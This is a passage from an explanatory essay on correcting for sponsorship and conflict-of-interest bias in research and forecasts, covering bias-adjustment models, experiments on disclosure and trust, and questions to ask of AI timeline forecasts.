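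The simplest correction uses the average author effect. If sponsored cost-effectiveness ratios run 33% low, as Xie and Zhou's data suggest, a sponsored figure of $40,000 per QALY becomes 40,000 / 0.67, or about $60,000. (Adding 33% to $40,000 would give only about $53,000, which is too small a correction.)

The average may be wrong for the study in hand. Suppose half of sponsored analyses are accurate and the other half report ratios 66% too low. The ratios are then 33% too low on average, but the right figure for this drug is either $40,000 or about $118,000. Xie and Zhou's confidence interval, 26% to 40%, describes uncertainty about the average gap, not how much the gap varies from study to study.

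The correction also uses independent analysts as the standard, converting a sponsored figure into what they would typically report. The result is accurate only if they are right on average and the two groups study equally good products. In the English appraisals, both sides judged the same drugs. Applying the 25% gap found there would turn $40,000 into about $53,000, but this figure still assumes that the reviewers were right.

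### Formal bias adjustment

Medical statisticians have a procedure for estimating the bias in particular studies. *Bias modelling in evidence synthesis* (Turner, Spiegelhalter and colleagues, 2009) applied it to eight studies of anti-D immunoglobulin, an injection that prevents some pregnant women from producing antibodies that could harm a later baby. Only one of the eight was a randomized trial.

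The team described an ideal version of each study. Four assessors, who were the paper's authors, then compared the real study with the ideal one, and the ideal one with the question that British health officials needed to answer. For each possible bias, every assessor marked a range that they thought was twice as likely to contain the true bias as to miss it. An assessor who suspects a bias but can't tell its direction can mark a range centered on zero, which makes the result less certain without shifting it.

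Before the adjustment, the odds ratio for producing the antibodies was 0.28 (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.46). Afterward it was 0.25 (0.11 to 0.56). The best estimate changed little, partly because some biases had exaggerated the injection's effect and others had hidden some of it. But the variance of the estimate, on a logarithmic scale, almost tripled. The evidence that the injection works remained strong, but it was much less precise than it had appeared from the original interval.

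The result was similar whichever assessor's judgments the team used, with odds ratios from 0.25 to 0.31. However, four colleagues may share blind spots. Jung and Aloe (2025), in *Bayesian workflow for bias-adjustment model in meta-analysis*, also warn that models of this kind are sensitive to the prior beliefs analysts put into them.

The checklist that Turner and colleagues used covers items such as randomization, blinding and patient dropout, but not funding. An assessor could enter sponsorship under "other bias suspected", but this would count the same problem twice if the sponsor had influenced the trial through a flaw already on the list. The method also leaves analysts to deal with publication bias separately, although that was probably the main cause of the sponsorship effect in the psychiatric trials Oostrom studied.

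### How readers discount in practice

Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues tested how funding affects doctors' confidence in clinical trials. They gave 269 internists summaries of trials of three invented drugs, and randomly varied how rigorous each trial was and who had funded it. The doctors had more confidence in rigorous trials, but less in industry-funded ones, and were less willing to prescribe the drugs tested in industry-funded trials. The Petrie-Flom Center (2012) reports that the doctors discounted these trials regardless of their quality, which worried Kesselheim's team.

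In the model, a large, well-designed trial should get a smaller discount because it leaves less room for bias. Some discount can still be reasonable, since readers cannot tell from even a rigorous trial whether the sponsor left other trials unpublished.

*The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, a similar experiment with Dutch psychiatrists, however, found no link between a disclosed industry sponsor and how credible they considered a trial, although they said they distrusted the industry. Researchers do seem to discount work by authors with conflicts of interest. *Do Conflict of Interests Disclosures Work?* found that when authors disclosed a conflict after journals changed their policies, the disclosure reduced citations to their earlier articles.

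In *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas*, Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues (2025) described research findings to economists and members of the American public, then revealed a conflict of interest. Trust fell by 28% on average. It fell by 37% if the author had received $10,000 in consulting fees and by 44% if the fee was $1 million, so a fee a hundred times larger lowered trust by only 7 more percentage points. The largest fall, 52%, came when the company that supplied the data had the right to review the paper before its release. These percentages depend on how the team converted answers such as "somewhat" into numbers. They also measure how much trust readers lost, which may be more or less than the bias in the research warrants.

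### When authors expect a discount

Disclosing a conflict of interest can change the advice given. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) had students estimate the value of coins in a jar. The estimators saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away and got advice from students who had examined it closely. Estimators and some advisers earned more when the estimate was accurate, while other advisers earned more when it was high.

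The jars contained $18.16 on average. Advisers paid for accuracy suggested $16.48, those with an undisclosed conflict suggested $20.16, and those with a disclosed conflict suggested $24.16. Some of the gap could reflect sincere differences in what the advisers thought the jars held. But Cain's dissertation, *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, also compares the advice with the advisers' private estimates. Advisers with an undisclosed conflict suggested $3.32 more than they privately estimated, and those with a disclosed conflict suggested over $7 more.

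Cain offers two explanations. Advisers may exaggerate to offset the discount they expect, or they may feel freer to mislead someone who has been warned. Estimators generally discounted biased advice too little.

Sah repeated a later version of the experiment that used house prices, and again found that disclosure led advisers to give more biased advice. Disclosure had little or no detectable effect on how much people discounted the advice. When Sah pooled the replication with the original study, people who received advice were financially worse off with disclosure.

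In some other experiments, disclosure made advice less biased. *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) argues that such experiments often make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. Advisers who merely lean toward a convenient answer may see nothing to correct.

A forecaster who expects readers to discount a forecast can exaggerate it to compensate. If they want readers to believe 4 years and expect them to add 2, they can report 2. A correction based on past forecasts would then be too small. A project promoter can defeat a standard uplift in much the same way, by lowering the original cost estimate.

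### Questions to ask of an AI forecast

AI companies have interests in both earlier and later dates, so readers cannot tell from those interests which way to adjust the companies' forecasts. Readers can learn more by asking which inputs most affect the result. In the AI Futures Project's simplest model, changing only the current speedup from AI moved one milestone from 13 months away to 44. A reader with time to check only one input should check that speedup, and ask who measured it and how.

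It also helps to know whether people with opposite interests or expectations accept the important inputs or the conclusion, as Jurkovic accepted Anthropic's low risk rating. Their agreement is weaker evidence if both sides rely on the same data.

A scored record of past forecasts can help readers decide how much to adjust a new one. Todd's rule of thumb, for example, is to read a company leader's "one year" as one to three years, though he bases this on a single period of fast progress. But over the 18 months he reviewed, a reader who discounted the leaders' forecasts by replacing their dates with the superforecasters' later ones would usually have ended up further from the truth.

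Readers should also ask what the authors might have left unpublished. A group that updates its forecast on a fixed schedule can less easily withhold an unwelcome result than a company that decides each time whether to publish. The same concern applies to outside reviews if the company can veto them. In the survey by Barrios and colleagues, trust rose by 12% when readers learned that a data provider had given up its right to review the paper.

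### One-sided and double discounts

People tend to discount research more for conflicts of interest found in other fields than for those found in their own. Barrios and colleagues described to economists a study of a trading strategy whose author had received $1 million in consulting fees from a company using such strategies. Trust fell by 15% among financial economists and by 36% among economists who study competition between firms. When the author was a paid expert witness for a company in a merger case, trust fell by 39% among financial economists and by 23% among competition economists.

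Discounting only one side's forecasts can create disagreement between readers who had agreed. Suppose two readers both expect an AI milestone in 10 years. An AI company reports 4 years and a skeptical academic reports 16, each with noise of 3 years. If each reader allows for the same possible bias in both reports, the reports cancel out and both estimates stay at 10 years. But if one reader allows for possible bias (B = 4) only in the company's report and the other only in the academic's, their estimates become 12 and 8 years. *Biased Information and Opinion Polarisation* (Suen, 2025) shows more generally that people who disagree about a source's bias can drift further apart as they receive more of the same information.

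One safeguard is to choose the discount before seeing the result. Turner and colleagues recommend that assessors judge a study's relevance without knowing its results. A reader can likewise decide how much to trust a laboratory or a campaign group on a question before looking up the date it forecast.

A reader can easily discount a paper twice for the same conflict of interest. Suppose a reader would give a paper 100 points of trust if it had no conflict and 60 if it had one, and expects 40% of papers to have one. Before checking, the reader should give a paper 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 60, or 84 points. If the paper turns out to have a conflict, trust should fall from 84 to 60, a drop of 29%. Taking the full 40% discount (from 100 to 60) off 84 would leave about 50, which is too low because the 84 already allowed for a possible conflict.

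A reader can also discount the same lean more than once when an author's traits overlap. A safety researcher may be worried about AI, work for an advocacy group and have a funder who shares the worry. If someone measured the author effect of each trait separately, each figure would include part of the effects of the other two, so a reader who subtracted all three would remove much of the same lean three times.
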